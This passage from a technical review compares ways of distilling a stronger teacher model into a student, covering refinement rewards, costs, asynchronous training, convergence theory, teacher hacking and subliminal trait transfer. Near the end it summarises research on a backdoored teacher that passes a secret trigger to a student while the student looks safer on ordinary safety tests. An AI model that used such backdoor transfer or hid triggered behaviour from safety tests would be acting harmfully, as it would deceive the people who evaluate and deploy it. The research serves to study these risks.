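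An edit costs more than a label because writing a token costs four times as much as reading one. To edit one of those 400-token answers, the teacher reads 400 tokens and writes about 400. This costs $0.0003, two and a half times as much as comparing two answers, but the student has to write only one answer per pair. CLAIR's 32,000 revisions would cost about $10 at this price, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used the more expensive GPT-4-turbo.

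The preference data in RLfR's own experiments involved no human labels either. According to the December revision, a reference-free version of COMET scored the student's translation and the teacher's, and the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer. Because the student's translation could win, the DPO run is a somewhat fairer baseline than one that always prefers the teacher's. Automatic scoring also made the labels nearly free. RLfR did better than DPO on these pairs, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it against the human-labelled data that Slator describes it as replacing.

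### How a dataset ages

When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, about 80% of the preferred answers came from models that ranked below the student on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

The labels were still correct. If one answer deserves 8 out of 10 and another deserves 6, the first is better, however good newer models are. But if a student model's own answers deserve a 9, training it to make the first answer more likely may make it worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who give this example, designed their anchored losses to prevent this.

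Prompts stay useful longer than answers, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts when they built their newer pairs. The developer still needs new answers and new labels or edits, and may have to repeat this work for each new generation of student. A suitable loss can postpone the work, since the student still improved when trained on the old pairs, as Geng and colleagues' student did when trained on answers from weak models.

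RLfR's drafts don't age in this way, and its source sentences, like prompts, can serve for a long time.

### The price of RLfR's teacher

With eight drafts for each of 560 sentences per step, 400 steps of RLfR require 1,792,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues estimate that each call has 63 tokens of input and 63 of output, so the price in dollars is

$$1{,}792{,}000 \times 63 \times \frac{0.15 + 0.60}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 85$$

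The input estimate is probably too low. The refinement instructions are about 85 words long, which is already more than 63 tokens, and the teacher must also read the source sentence and the draft. If the instructions take 120 tokens and the source sentence and draft take 63 each, the input is 246 tokens and the total rises to about $134. That is still very little for a training run, although a teacher priced twenty times higher would cost about $2,700.

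The teacher had already produced more than this before the loop began. Lee and colleagues give the size of the SFT data as 400,000 examples per language pair in one place and 400,000 per translation direction in another. With five pairs and ten directions, that is either two million or four million translations. The table's cost for them assumes the same 63 tokens of input and output, because Lee and colleagues cost only the refinements.

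| Teacher's task | Outputs | Price |
|---|---|---|
| SFT translations, if 400,000 per language pair | 2,000,000 | $95 |
| SFT translations, if 400,000 per direction | 4,000,000 | $189 |
| Refinements over 400 steps | 1,792,000 | $85 |
| Refinements for one pass through the source sentences | 400,000 | $19 |
| One fixed reference per source sentence | 50,000 | $2 |

The run with fixed references and the DPO run both reused translations from the SFT data, so neither cost even the $2. RLfR's lead over them therefore cost roughly $85 to $134 extra in teacher calls.

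These figures weaken the claim that refinement removes the burden of curating data. RLfR removes the need to collect and rank alternative translations, but it starts from a student trained on millions of the teacher's translations. Somebody had to choose the web text for those, decide how much of it to use and arrange the translation. Writing the refinement prompt also involves some curation. Its instruction to localise names affects all 1.8 million edits, so an unwise instruction can do as much harm as a badly labelled dataset.

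RLfR's teacher made 56 times as many edits as CLAIR needed, although each was much shorter. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained on the same CLAIR revisions for 18 passes with each of five losses, or 90 passes in all. Editing a fresh draft for every prompt on every pass would have required 2.88 million revisions of long answers.

Storing and reusing the refinements from RLfR's first pass would also save money, but only about $66. A better reason to store a teacher's work is that it saves time and lets the developer check it.

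### Waiting for the teacher

In the basic loop, an update can't begin until the student has finished its drafts and the teacher has returned its edits. Suppose a provider handles 100 requests at a time and each takes a second. The 4,480 refinements in one RLfR step then take about 45 seconds, and those in 400 steps take about five hours. A single slow or failed request can delay the whole batch, and the hardware that trains the student is idle during the wait.

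A stored dataset has no such delay, and the developer can inspect it before any training. If the RLfR student picked up its habit of converting inches to centimetres from the teacher, a search of stored edits for altered numbers could have revealed the problem, and a change to the prompt might have fixed it. In a live loop, the developer can log the edits, but the student learns from each one moments after the teacher writes it, before anybody has read the log.

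Stored data also makes experiments easier to compare. Two runs with different learning rates can use exactly the same drafts and edits, and the developer pays for them once. In a live loop, the two students soon write different drafts, so each run needs its own edits, and the runs differ in their data as well as their learning rate.

### Scoring the drafts in advance

On-policy distillation has a similar problem, except that the teacher usually runs on the developer's own GPUs, where it takes up space that the student could use. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) removes the teacher from the training stage. It first trains the student with SFT on the teacher's answers. The student then writes one draft per prompt, and the teacher scores these drafts once, as in Semi-OPD.

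For an 8-billion-parameter student, this reduced the compute from 120 GPU hours to 30. Writing the drafts took 10 hours, scoring them took 4, and training took 16. For a 4-billion-parameter student, the total fell from 72 hours to 20. (These stages add up to the full totals, so the totals exclude the SFT stage and the teacher's answers for it.) The larger student was also more accurate, averaging 57.0% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 55.6% after ordinary on-policy distillation.

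The saving grows when a developer repeats the training. Five runs with different settings would take about 94 GPU hours, because the 14 hours of drafting and scoring happen only once, while five ordinary runs would take 600. Storing the teacher's output also makes it possible to train on machines that can't hold both models at once. Wu and colleagues couldn't fit a student and a teacher with 30 billion parameters each in the memory of a machine with eight H100 GPUs, but they could train the student there after the teacher had finished.

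They also prove a limit on how far the update from stored drafts can differ from the update from fresh ones:

$$\|\nabla J_{\mathrm{fresh}} - \nabla J_{\mathrm{stored}}\| \le G\,\sigma_A \sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right] - 1$$

Here $G$ bounds how strongly a token's log-probability responds to a change in the weights, $\sigma_A$ bounds the size of the advantages, and the average is over drafts from the student before distillation. At the start of training, the current and original students are identical, so $\chi^2$ is zero and the two updates agree. Suppose the original student writes each of two drafts half the time, and training changes this to 80% and 20%. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.6 and 0.4, their average square is 1.36, and $\chi^2$ is 0.36.

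The limit is much less useful for long drafts, because the ratio for a whole draft is a product over its tokens. If each token multiplies the average squared ratio by 1.01, then $\chi^2$ is about 0.9 for a 63-token translation and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token solution. The evidence for using stored drafts with long solutions therefore comes from experiments. Drift may matter even more in tasks with many steps, such as the agentic searches that *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses to examine Wu and colleagues' method.

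Stored scores are also tied to one teacher. When Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter student on Qwen3-32B's answers and then distilled from QwQ-32B, the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 6.8 points lower than with Qwen3-32B in both stages. The same change lowered accuracy by 3.7 points with ordinary on-policy distillation. A developer who switches teachers may therefore have to repeat the SFT stage as well as the scoring.

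In Semi-OPD, Zhao and colleagues skip that SFT stage by starting from students that already follow instructions. Their training was up to 11.4 times faster than ordinary on-policy distillation, and the resulting models were usually at least as accurate. For the Nemotron-Cascade 2 pair, whose student and teacher were already very similar, training was 4.5 times faster. Part of the largest speedup may come from shorter drafts, since the fresh drafts of badly matched pairs grew longer during training.

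### Training on slightly older drafts

A developer can also keep renewing the drafts without waiting for the newest ones. In *asynchronous* training, some GPUs generate drafts while others update the student, so each update uses drafts from a version of the student that is a few updates old. *AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) applied this to on-policy distillation on a machine with eight GPUs. One GPU ran the teacher. The other seven alternated between drafting and training in the ordinary version and divided the two jobs between them in the asynchronous version.

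The table gives the results of one set of runs. Speed is in thousands of training tokens per second, and accuracy is on AIME 2024.

| Student | Speed, waiting | Speed, asynchronous | Accuracy, waiting | Accuracy, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.7 | 23.4 | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.5 | 15.8 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 7.5 | 14.5 | 26.6% | 28.7% |

Across all the experiments, training was between 1.6 and 3.8 times as fast. The accuracy differences are small for a test with 30 problems, and in a second set of runs the asynchronous 8-billion-parameter student scored about one point lower.

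Old drafts did lower accuracy in one version of the update, where Kang and colleagues kept the advantages calculated when the student wrote the draft, as PPO does, but left out PPO's clipping. Accuracy on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions fell by about eight points each time the delay roughly doubled. Recalculating the student's side of each advantage just before the update made this drop much smaller, as did having the teacher score several possible next tokens at each position instead of one. With both changes and 16 scored tokens per position, accuracy fell by about 0.7 points per doubling.

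*Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to a student that acts as its own teacher. It rejects drafts older than a certain age and gives less weight to positions where the teacher's next-token predictions are uncertain.

RLfR could use a similar schedule, with the teacher refining one batch while the student trains on the previous one. A refinement is still a valid correction of its draft after the student has changed, and the probability ratio in RLfR's update allows for a small difference between the student that wrote the draft and the student being trained. Lee and colleagues don't report trying this.

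### Access to the teacher

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, so the developer usually has to run the teacher. RLfR needs only the teacher's text, so a small team can rent a model it could not host, even from a provider that returns nothing else.

Renting a teacher also has the disadvantage that the provider's terms may forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs. RLfR discards the teacher's words after calculating a reward, but this wouldn't necessarily avoid such a rule, because the outputs still determine the update, and RLfR's SFT stage trains on them directly. Whether a translation model competes with a general assistant would depend on the wording of the terms. The same rule could apply to AI-labelled preference pairs and to stored revisions like CLAIR's, so it favours static data only if people wrote the labels.

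A provider can also change or withdraw a model. The developer then cannot keep the teacher frozen, and nobody can repeat the run exactly, whereas stored edits remain available. A teacher with downloadable weights avoids this problem, and its licence may be more permissive. Misra and colleagues used one, Qwen3 32B, to edit their students' drafts. With such a teacher, the developer pays for GPUs instead of API calls, and the teacher again takes up hardware that the student could use.

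## How the gap between student and teacher changes during training

Lee and colleagues say that RLfR narrows the gap between student and teacher at every training step, but their published curves don't measure the gap directly. There is some theoretical reason to expect a student to catch up with a teacher that edits its outputs, though in on-policy distillation a student sometimes drifts away from its teacher.

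### Learning from slightly better answers

The oldest argument of this kind comes from *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012), which studies a system that gives a user an answer and receives a slightly better one. One example is a translation website whose users correct some of its output. The users never give scores, and they don't have to know the best answer.

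Suppose that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ has a usefulness $U(x,y)$, which the learner can't observe. In round $t$ the learner answers $y_t$, the user corrects this to $\bar{y}_t$, and the best possible answer is $y_t^*$. The condition on the feedback is

$$U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t)\big) - \xi_t$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, each correction has to recover at least a tenth of the usefulness that the learner's answer lacks. The term $\xi_t$ is the amount by which a correction falls short of this target, and is zero if the correction meets it.

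The learner describes each answer by a list of numerical features, gives every feature a weight, and offers the answer with the highest weighted sum. After each correction, it adds the features of the corrected answer to its weights and subtracts the features of its own. If the true usefulness is also a weighted sum of these features, with weights $w_*$, the learner's average shortfall from the best answers over $T$ rounds is at most

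$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ is the greatest length a feature vector can have. Take $R\|w_*\| = 1$, so that usefulness lies between −1 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and every correction meets its target, the limit is 0.2 after 10,000 rounds and 0.02 after a million. The learner approaches the best answers even if no user ever writes one.

The proof compares how fast the weights grow in length with how fast they move in the direction of $w_*$. The learner always gives the answer that its current weights score highest, so the correction never scores higher under those weights, and their length grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Each real improvement moves the weights in the direction of $w_*$. If the improvements stayed large, this movement would grow in proportion to $T$ and eventually exceed the length of the weights, which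 is impossible. The improvements must therefore shrink, and the shortfall must shrink too, because each improvement is at least a fixed fraction of it.

Bad corrections limit this. If corrections miss their target by 0.01 on average, the first term stays at 0.1 however long the learner trains. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the quality of real feedback in a study where 16 students answered questions with Google. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. The new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

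The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because a language model's quality is not a weighted sum of known features. The learner's update is also closer to DPO on drafts and edits than to RLfR, because it uses the content of the correction. The result still shows that an editor who only partly fixes each draft can, in principle, lead a student to the best answers.

### How much closer one round of editing gets

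Misra and colleagues prove something stronger about the texts that come out of editing. They measure the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make them identical. Write $\pi$ for the student, $\pi_\star$ for their ideal policy, and $q \circ \pi$ for the distribution of texts that results when the student writes drafts and a user edits them. Their contraction lemma is

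$$\| q \circ \pi - \pi_\star \|_{\mathrm{TV}} \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\, \| \pi - \pi_\star \|_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

where $\gamma$ is again the smallest chance, over all drafts, that an edit produces the best answer.

The proof uses two properties of editing. First, under the balance equation, editing leaves the ideal distribution unchanged, because as much probability flows from any text A to any text B as flows back. Second, editing sends at least a fraction $\gamma$ of every draft's probability to the same best answer. This fraction is the same whatever the source of the drafts, so any difference between the student and the ideal policy can remain only in the other $1-\gamma$.

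If the student starts at a distance of 0.8, the lemma gives these upper limits:

| Rounds of editing | $\gamma = 0.3$ | $\gamma = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

Guaranteeing a distance below 0.1 takes six rounds in the first case and 41 in the second.

The lemma describes the edited texts and not the student. A student follows the same path only if it learns to write the edited texts itself and then produces new drafts for the next round. Misra and colleagues analyse a loop of this kind, which uses SFT on fresh edits in each round, though their experiments used only stored edits. The editor has to treat the new drafts as the lemma assumes, and the model has to be capable of representing the distribution of edited texts. Each round of SFT also adds some error, because the student sees a limited number of edits:

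$$\text{new distance} \;\le\; (1-\gamma) \times \text{old distance} + \text{fitting error}$$

If the fitting error is the same in every round, the upper limit on the distance levels off at the error divided by $\gamma$. With an error of 0.03, the remaining distance can be up to 0.1 when $\gamma$ is 0.3 and up to 0.6 when $\gamma$ is 0.05. The latter is three quarters of the original distance. Misra and colleagues avoid this levelling off by collecting more edits each round, about twice as many as in the previous round when $\gamma$ is 0.3.

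RLfR doesn't meet these conditions, because it never trains the student to write the refinements. A high $\gamma$ also conflicts with light editing. If a teacher turned every draft of a sentence into the same best translation, $\gamma$ would be 1, but the teacher would in effect be supplying a fixed reference. A teacher that edits lightly keeps each draft's harmless choices, so different drafts become different refinements. Its $\gamma$ may therefore be close to zero, and the lemma then guarantees almost nothing. The coactive learning condition suits light edits better, since it requires only that each edit recover some of the missing quality, whatever the resulting text.

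### What RLfR's training curves measure

Lee and colleagues plot three quantities over the training of ZLM-2.3B. The reward rose, the length of the translations stayed within a narrow band, and the COMET score peaked at step 416 before slipping slightly. They read the rising reward as evidence that the student was absorbing the teacher's corrections. (The caption describes the run as a mixture of "supervised and refinement-based updates". The loop has no supervised updates, so this may mean the even mixture of COMET and edit distance in the reward.)

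If the reward did include edit distance, the rise in reward is weak evidence about the gap. RLfR rescales the similarities within each batch, so the edit part of the reward stays the same when every draft improves equally or every edit shrinks by half. Suppose a batch has a mean similarity of 0.70 and a 90th percentile of 0.90, and one draft has a similarity of 0.80. Halving every edit raises these numbers to 0.85, 0.95 and 0.90. The draft is still halfway between the mean and the 90th percentile, so its edit reward stays at 0.5.

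The average edit reward depends on how similarity scores are distributed within a batch, so it can rise while the drafts get worse. If five of ten drafts have a similarity of 0.6 and five have 0.8, the mean is 0.7. Half the drafts get a reward of −1 and half get 1, so the average reward is 0. If nine drafts have a similarity of 0.6 and one has 0.1, the mean falls to 0.55. The nine drafts above the mean get 1 and the other gets −1, so the average reward rises to 0.8.

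The COMET part of the reward is not rescaled this way, so a rise in it would mean that drafts had moved closer to their refinements. But it probably rose very little. With the mixed reward, ZLM-2.3B's average COMET score on FLORES-200 increased by about half a point out of 100 over all of training. A similar increase in COMET measured against the refinements would add only about 0.005 to the total reward.

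The COMET curve is better evidence of improvement, because it compares the student's output with a fixed set of professional translations. It shows that the student got better and then stopped improving. It doesn't show how far the student remained from the teacher, since the main results include no score for the teacher.

### Measuring the gap directly

A developer could measure the gap by having the student translate a set of held-out source sentences at regular intervals during training. The teacher would refine each translation, and the developer would record the raw edit distance and the share of drafts the teacher left unchanged. With 1,000 sentences and ten checkpoints, this would cost less than a dollar at GPT-4o-mini prices. Misra and colleagues scored their students in much the same way, but only at the end of training.

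A teacher may edit text that needs no correction, so measuring the gap by how much it edits requires a baseline. If the teacher changes 8% of the characters in its own translations, a student has caught up by this measure when the teacher changes 8% of the characters in the student's drafts. A separate quality score would also be necessary, since the edits could shrink because the student had learned to make errors that the teacher misses.

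*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) uses a fixed set of texts to measure the gap during on-policy distillation. Before training, the student, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote eight solutions to each of 48 mathematics problems. The researchers compared the student's next-token probabilities with those of its teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, at sampled positions in these solutions. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence fell from 0.774 to 0.548 after 20 training steps, to 0.448 after 40, and to 0.404 after 60. Each 20 steps reduced the divergence by less than half as much as the previous 20. If this pattern continued, the divergence would level off at about 0.37, nearly half its starting value.

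After 40 steps, the student had largely stopped producing text like the original drafts. 99% of the sampled openings had become less likely, so fresh drafts provided little further practice on them. When the last 20 steps used the original drafts instead, the divergence on those drafts fell to 0.370. The divergence on the student's newer drafts fell less, from 0.427 to 0.400, compared with 0.370 when training continued on fresh drafts. The measured gap depends on which drafts the developer uses to measure it.

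The students trained by Yang and colleagues moved closer to their teacher's probabilities while solving fewer problems, so test scores give a more practical measure of the gap. The table uses results from Zhao and colleagues and from *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), all for ordinary on-policy distillation with fresh drafts. The last column is the share of the original accuracy gap that training closed.

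| Student | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Its own mathematics expert | 67.1% | 74.1% | 74.4% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 18.3% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 61% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.0% | 26.2% | 47.5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker3-7B | 28.2% | 36.4% | 56.0% | 29% |

The first student almost matched its teacher, but the teacher was a closely related model that started only seven points ahead. The two Qwen3 students did better with stored drafts, which closed 89% of the gap for the larger and 80% for the smaller. Fu and colleagues used different test problems, so their percentage is only roughly comparable with the others.

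### When few edits remain

As a student improves, the teacher should return more of its drafts unchanged. For most methods, the training updates then shrink. In DPO, an unchanged draft is both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the two halves of the update cancel. In on-policy distillation, the advantage of each token approaches zero as the two models' predictions converge. SFT on a student's own unedited samples has no effect on average, though sampling noise can still change the weights.

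RLfR's formulas suggest that its rewards do not become smaller as the student improves, although Lee and colleagues say they do. Suppose the teacher leaves 85 out of 100 drafts unchanged and alters 2% of the characters in each of the others. The mean similarity is then 0.997, and the 90th percentile is 1. Every unchanged draft gets an edit reward of 1, and every draft with a tiny correction gets −1, the same penalty a complete rewrite would have received at the start. The edit reward stops having an effect only when the teacher returns every draft unchanged, because all drafts then get the same edit reward.

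Using COMET alone doesn't avoid this. RLfR divides the advantages by their standard deviation over the batch, so small differences in reward late in training have as much influence as large ones did earlier. These small differences may mostly reflect the teacher's wording preferences or quirks of COMET. Coactive learning theory raises a similar concern, because the shortfall that a correction has to reduce gets smaller while the teacher's own errors do not. The slight fall in COMET after step 416 fits this explanation but could also be noise. A developer can stop training when a held-out score peaks, or reduce the learning rate towards the end.

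### When drafts grow longer and drift away

The opposite problem appears in on-policy distillation. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained students on mathematics problems, using three pairings of student and teacher. Accuracy improved at first. Then, within about 30 steps, the share of drafts cut off by the length limit rose to almost all, from about half for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and 23% for the 7-billion-parameter students. The share ending in heavy repetition rose from almost zero to between 30% and 60%, and accuracy collapsed.

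A frozen teacher can encourage repetition because it scores each token given the text before it. Once a draft has repeated a sentence several times, another repetition is the most likely continuation. If the student gives the next repeated word a probability of 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.99, the word has a small positive advantage, whereas Fu and colleagues found that most ordinary tokens have a negative advantage. The teacher may penalise the token that starts the loop, but it then fails to penalise thousands of later tokens.

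Luo and colleagues found that repeated tokens had higher advantages than other tokens throughout training. This had little effect while repetition was rare. After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of other tokens. Each update then made repetition more likely, so the next set of drafts contained more of it. They prevented the collapse by penalising movement away from a reference model and by adding SFT on complete, correct solutions. Average accuracy was 7.2% higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation.

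#### Teachers that get lost in the student's text

Long drafts are a problem even without repetition. *ADWIN* (2026) reports that the share of drafts in which every token so far is one of the teacher's top choices falls rapidly with length. Small, accumulating differences would produce this pattern. If each token has a 99.5% chance of being among the teacher's top choices, about 22% of drafts will still qualify after 300 tokens, and fewer than 1% after 1,000.

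The teacher's performance also suffers. In *Less is More* (2026), a teacher finished solutions that a weaker student had begun. After about 300 tokens of the student's text, the teacher did no better than the student would have done alone, so the gap closed only because the teacher got worse. Training on just the first 50 to 200 tokens of each draft worked better than training on whole drafts. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on the whole text worked best for stored drafts, perhaps because those drafts were shorter and had not deteriorated.

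#### Mismatched end markers

Some of the lengthening occurs because the student and teacher may use different special tokens to end an answer. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) shows that the teacher can then give a low probability to the student's end token, which penalises the student for stopping and teaches it to carry on. Other special tokens cause similar errors. In Fu and colleagues' work, the student and teacher split the marker that opens a passage of reasoning into different pieces, so the teacher penalised the student for writing the right marker. Ignoring special tokens during training raised the student's average accuracy from 36.4% to 40.7%. Their full method, which compares the two models on several of the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, reached 41.5% with this fix and 41.7% without it. *SimpleOPD* (2026) also reports longer, more repetitive drafts in newer models,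 and addresses this by ignoring special tokens and penalising movement away from the original student.

#### Length alone is a poor warning sign

Longer drafts can also be a sign of progress, since a student may be learning to reason at greater length. In *Teaching a Moving Student*, the student's solutions grew from 759 tokens to 8,171 over 40 steps. Students that then returned to their original drafts wrote longer answers at test time than students that continued with fresh ones (12,116 tokens compared with 8,254) and were more accurate (29.4% compared with 26.5%). But in another experiment, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, students trained only on their original drafts completed fewer than a quarter of their answers, while students that renewed their drafts completed more than 90%. Fresh drafts are therefore not the only cause of excessive length, and a developer has to track repetition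 and unfinished answers as well as the number of tokens.

RLfR's stable lengths are reassuring but expected, because the source sentence largely determines how long a translation should be and the teacher receives the whole draft before editing it. If a draft repeated a phrase twenty times, the teacher would presumably delete the repetitions, and the large edit distance would lower the reward for every token in the draft.

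## How the results depend on the teacher

RLfR's reward measures how far a draft is from the teacher's version of it, so the teacher's mistakes become part of the reward. The teacher can leave an error in place, change something that was right, or rewrite a good sentence in its own style.

### Errors that a teacher misses or makes

The two failures that Lee and colleagues published help show the difference. The trained student translated the Korean word for copper as the city name "Guri", and gave the size of a 12-by-12-inch canvas as 30 by 30 centimetres. The conversion is close, but a frame ordered from it would be half a centimetre too small.

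Lee and colleagues don't trace either error to the teacher. The student may have guessed, or picked up the habit during SFT. But suppose some of its drafts correctly say "copper" and others say "Guri". If the teacher leaves both alone, both probably become more likely, and the error persists without becoming more likely relative to the correct answer. If the teacher changes "copper" to "Guri", only the correct draft loses reward, so every update moves the student towards the mistake. The same would happen if the teacher converted the canvas's dimensions to centimetres whenever a draft kept them in inches.

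In RLfR, a teacher that introduces errors does more harm than one that overlooks them. In SFT on the refinements, an error in the target text is equally harmful whether the student or the teacher put it there.

A developer could easily check whether the teacher was responsible by giving it both source texts, each with a correct and an incorrect draft, and seeing what it changes. A hundred such calls to GPT-4o-mini would cost about a cent.

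### What refiners improve

In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how nine language models revise literary translations in seven language pairs, without training the models. Each model translated a document and then revised its own translation up to four times. The most reliable method was to translate the whole document at once and then refine it sentence by sentence, with a simple request for a better translation.

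Professional translators marked the errors in the work of four models. The table shows how much refinement with the simple request changed each score, in points. (The overall score is not an average of the other three.)

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
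| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Fluency and style improved for all four models, but accuracy fell for three of them. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, whose first translations were by far the least accurate and so had the most to fix.

Refinement did better in side-by-side comparisons of DeepSeek-V3's first and refined translations. Translators found the refined passage more accurate 50% of the time and the original more accurate 16% of the time, with ties for the rest. The accuracy results depended heavily on the language. Leaving out ties, the refined version won 37 of 40 comparisons in Spanish but only 14 of 27 in German. On fluency, the refined version won almost every comparison that wasn't a tie.

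Tan and colleagues tested whether the models focused on the weak spots in a draft, as human editors usually do. A model's uncertainty about a word when translating was no better than chance at predicting whether it later changed that word. DeepSeek-V3's probabilities also suggest that it was polishing the text. After one round of sentence-by-sentence refinement, it assigned the new version a slightly higher probability than the old one when given only the translation, but a lower probability, by about 14% per token, when also given the source.

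Tan and colleagues conclude that a refiner moves a text towards what the refiner would have written itself, while the draft limits how far the text moves. This fits what happens when the refiner is much weaker or stronger than the model that wrote the draft. On a 100-point scale scored by another language model, DeepSeek-V3's translations fell from 85.7 to 75.9 after the much weaker Qwen2.5-14B refined them. When DeepSeek-V3 refined Qwen's translations, their score rose from 64.8 to 83.1.

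RLfR's teacher is much stronger than its students, so many of its early edits are probably real corrections. Later edits may mostly reflect taste. GPT-4o, which may have been RLfR's teacher, changed about 18% of the words when it refined its own literary translations sentence by sentence. A student that translated exactly like GPT-4o could therefore still lose reward because of heavy edits. Web text may give a refiner less room for polish than fiction does, but RLfR explicitly prompts its teacher for natural, idiomatic language.

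Prompting the teacher to focus on accuracy might help. When Tan and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3, its accuracy rose by 1.0 point, whereas it fell by 0.2 under the general request. The overall gain was smaller, at 2.3 points instead of 3.6, but that looks like a good trade for a teacher whose edits become a reward.

### Style in the teacher's scores

In on-policy distillation, the teacher doesn't edit the student's outputs, but its stylistic preferences still affect the update. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, sorted the tokens in 8,192 solutions to mathematics problems into style (discourse words, answer labels and formatting) and mathematics (numbers, operators and mathematical terms). The average gap between the teacher's log-probability and the student's was 1.23 for style tokens and 0.35 for mathematical ones. Since this gap sets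 the size of the update, a style token received about 3.5 times as much weight as a mathematical one on average. Mathematical tokens were nearly eight times as common, so they still received roughly twice as much weight in total.

Fang and colleagues instead set the size of each update by how far the student has already moved from its pre-trained base model. They use the teacher only to decide whether to apply the update, which they do if the teacher favours the same direction. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 52.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.9% after ordinary on-policy distillation. Less attention to style can explain only part of this gain, because the ratio between the two kinds of token fell only from 3.5 to 3.1.

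Students pick up a teacher's style. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's outputs. Shared phrases were an unreliable clue, but the student's typical sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech resembled the teacher's. This resemblance matters most when the judge is a language model that favors the same style.

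### Teacher hacking

A student can keep getting closer to its teacher while getting worse by the true standard. Tiapkin and colleagues named this *teacher hacking* in 2025, by analogy with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed reward model. To detect it, they treated an "oracle" model as correct by definition, trained a teacher to imitate the oracle, and trained a student to imitate the teacher. When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of outputs, it kept getting closer to the teacher but began to move away from the oracle. Generating new outputs during training largely prevented this.

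RLfR's drafts and refinements are new on every pass, so it should have some of this protection, but fresh drafts don't remove the danger completely. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 students on fresh drafts with 25 combinations of student and teacher, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. At first, the teacher's token scores and the student's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose together. In some runs accuracy later fell, and in all of those runs the teacher's scores kept rising.

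The student's performance fell most clearly with the smallest teacher. This is expected, because a student that learns to match a weaker teacher must eventually get worse. People training a student this way therefore can't use the teacher's own scores to decide when to stop.

### Traits that don't show in the text

A student may learn traits from its teacher that a reader could not detect in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, and might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed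 it in Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers have reported it in a small Gemma model.

Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. If so, training all of a student's weights should largely avoid it.

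Subliminal learning is unlikely to be a problem in RLfR because its teacher and students come from different model families. The risk is higher when the teacher and student are closely related, as in methods where the student teaches itself, such as SDPO, and methods that merge specialists trained from one model.

A deliberately corrupted teacher is a more direct threat. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack using a teacher with a backdoor, which made it behave harmfully only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. A clean student distilled on prompts that included the trigger acquired the backdoor. It also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. The attacker had to control both the teacher and some of the prompts, and the experiment is not evidence that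 clean teachers create backdoors by accident.

### When a stronger teacher is a worse one

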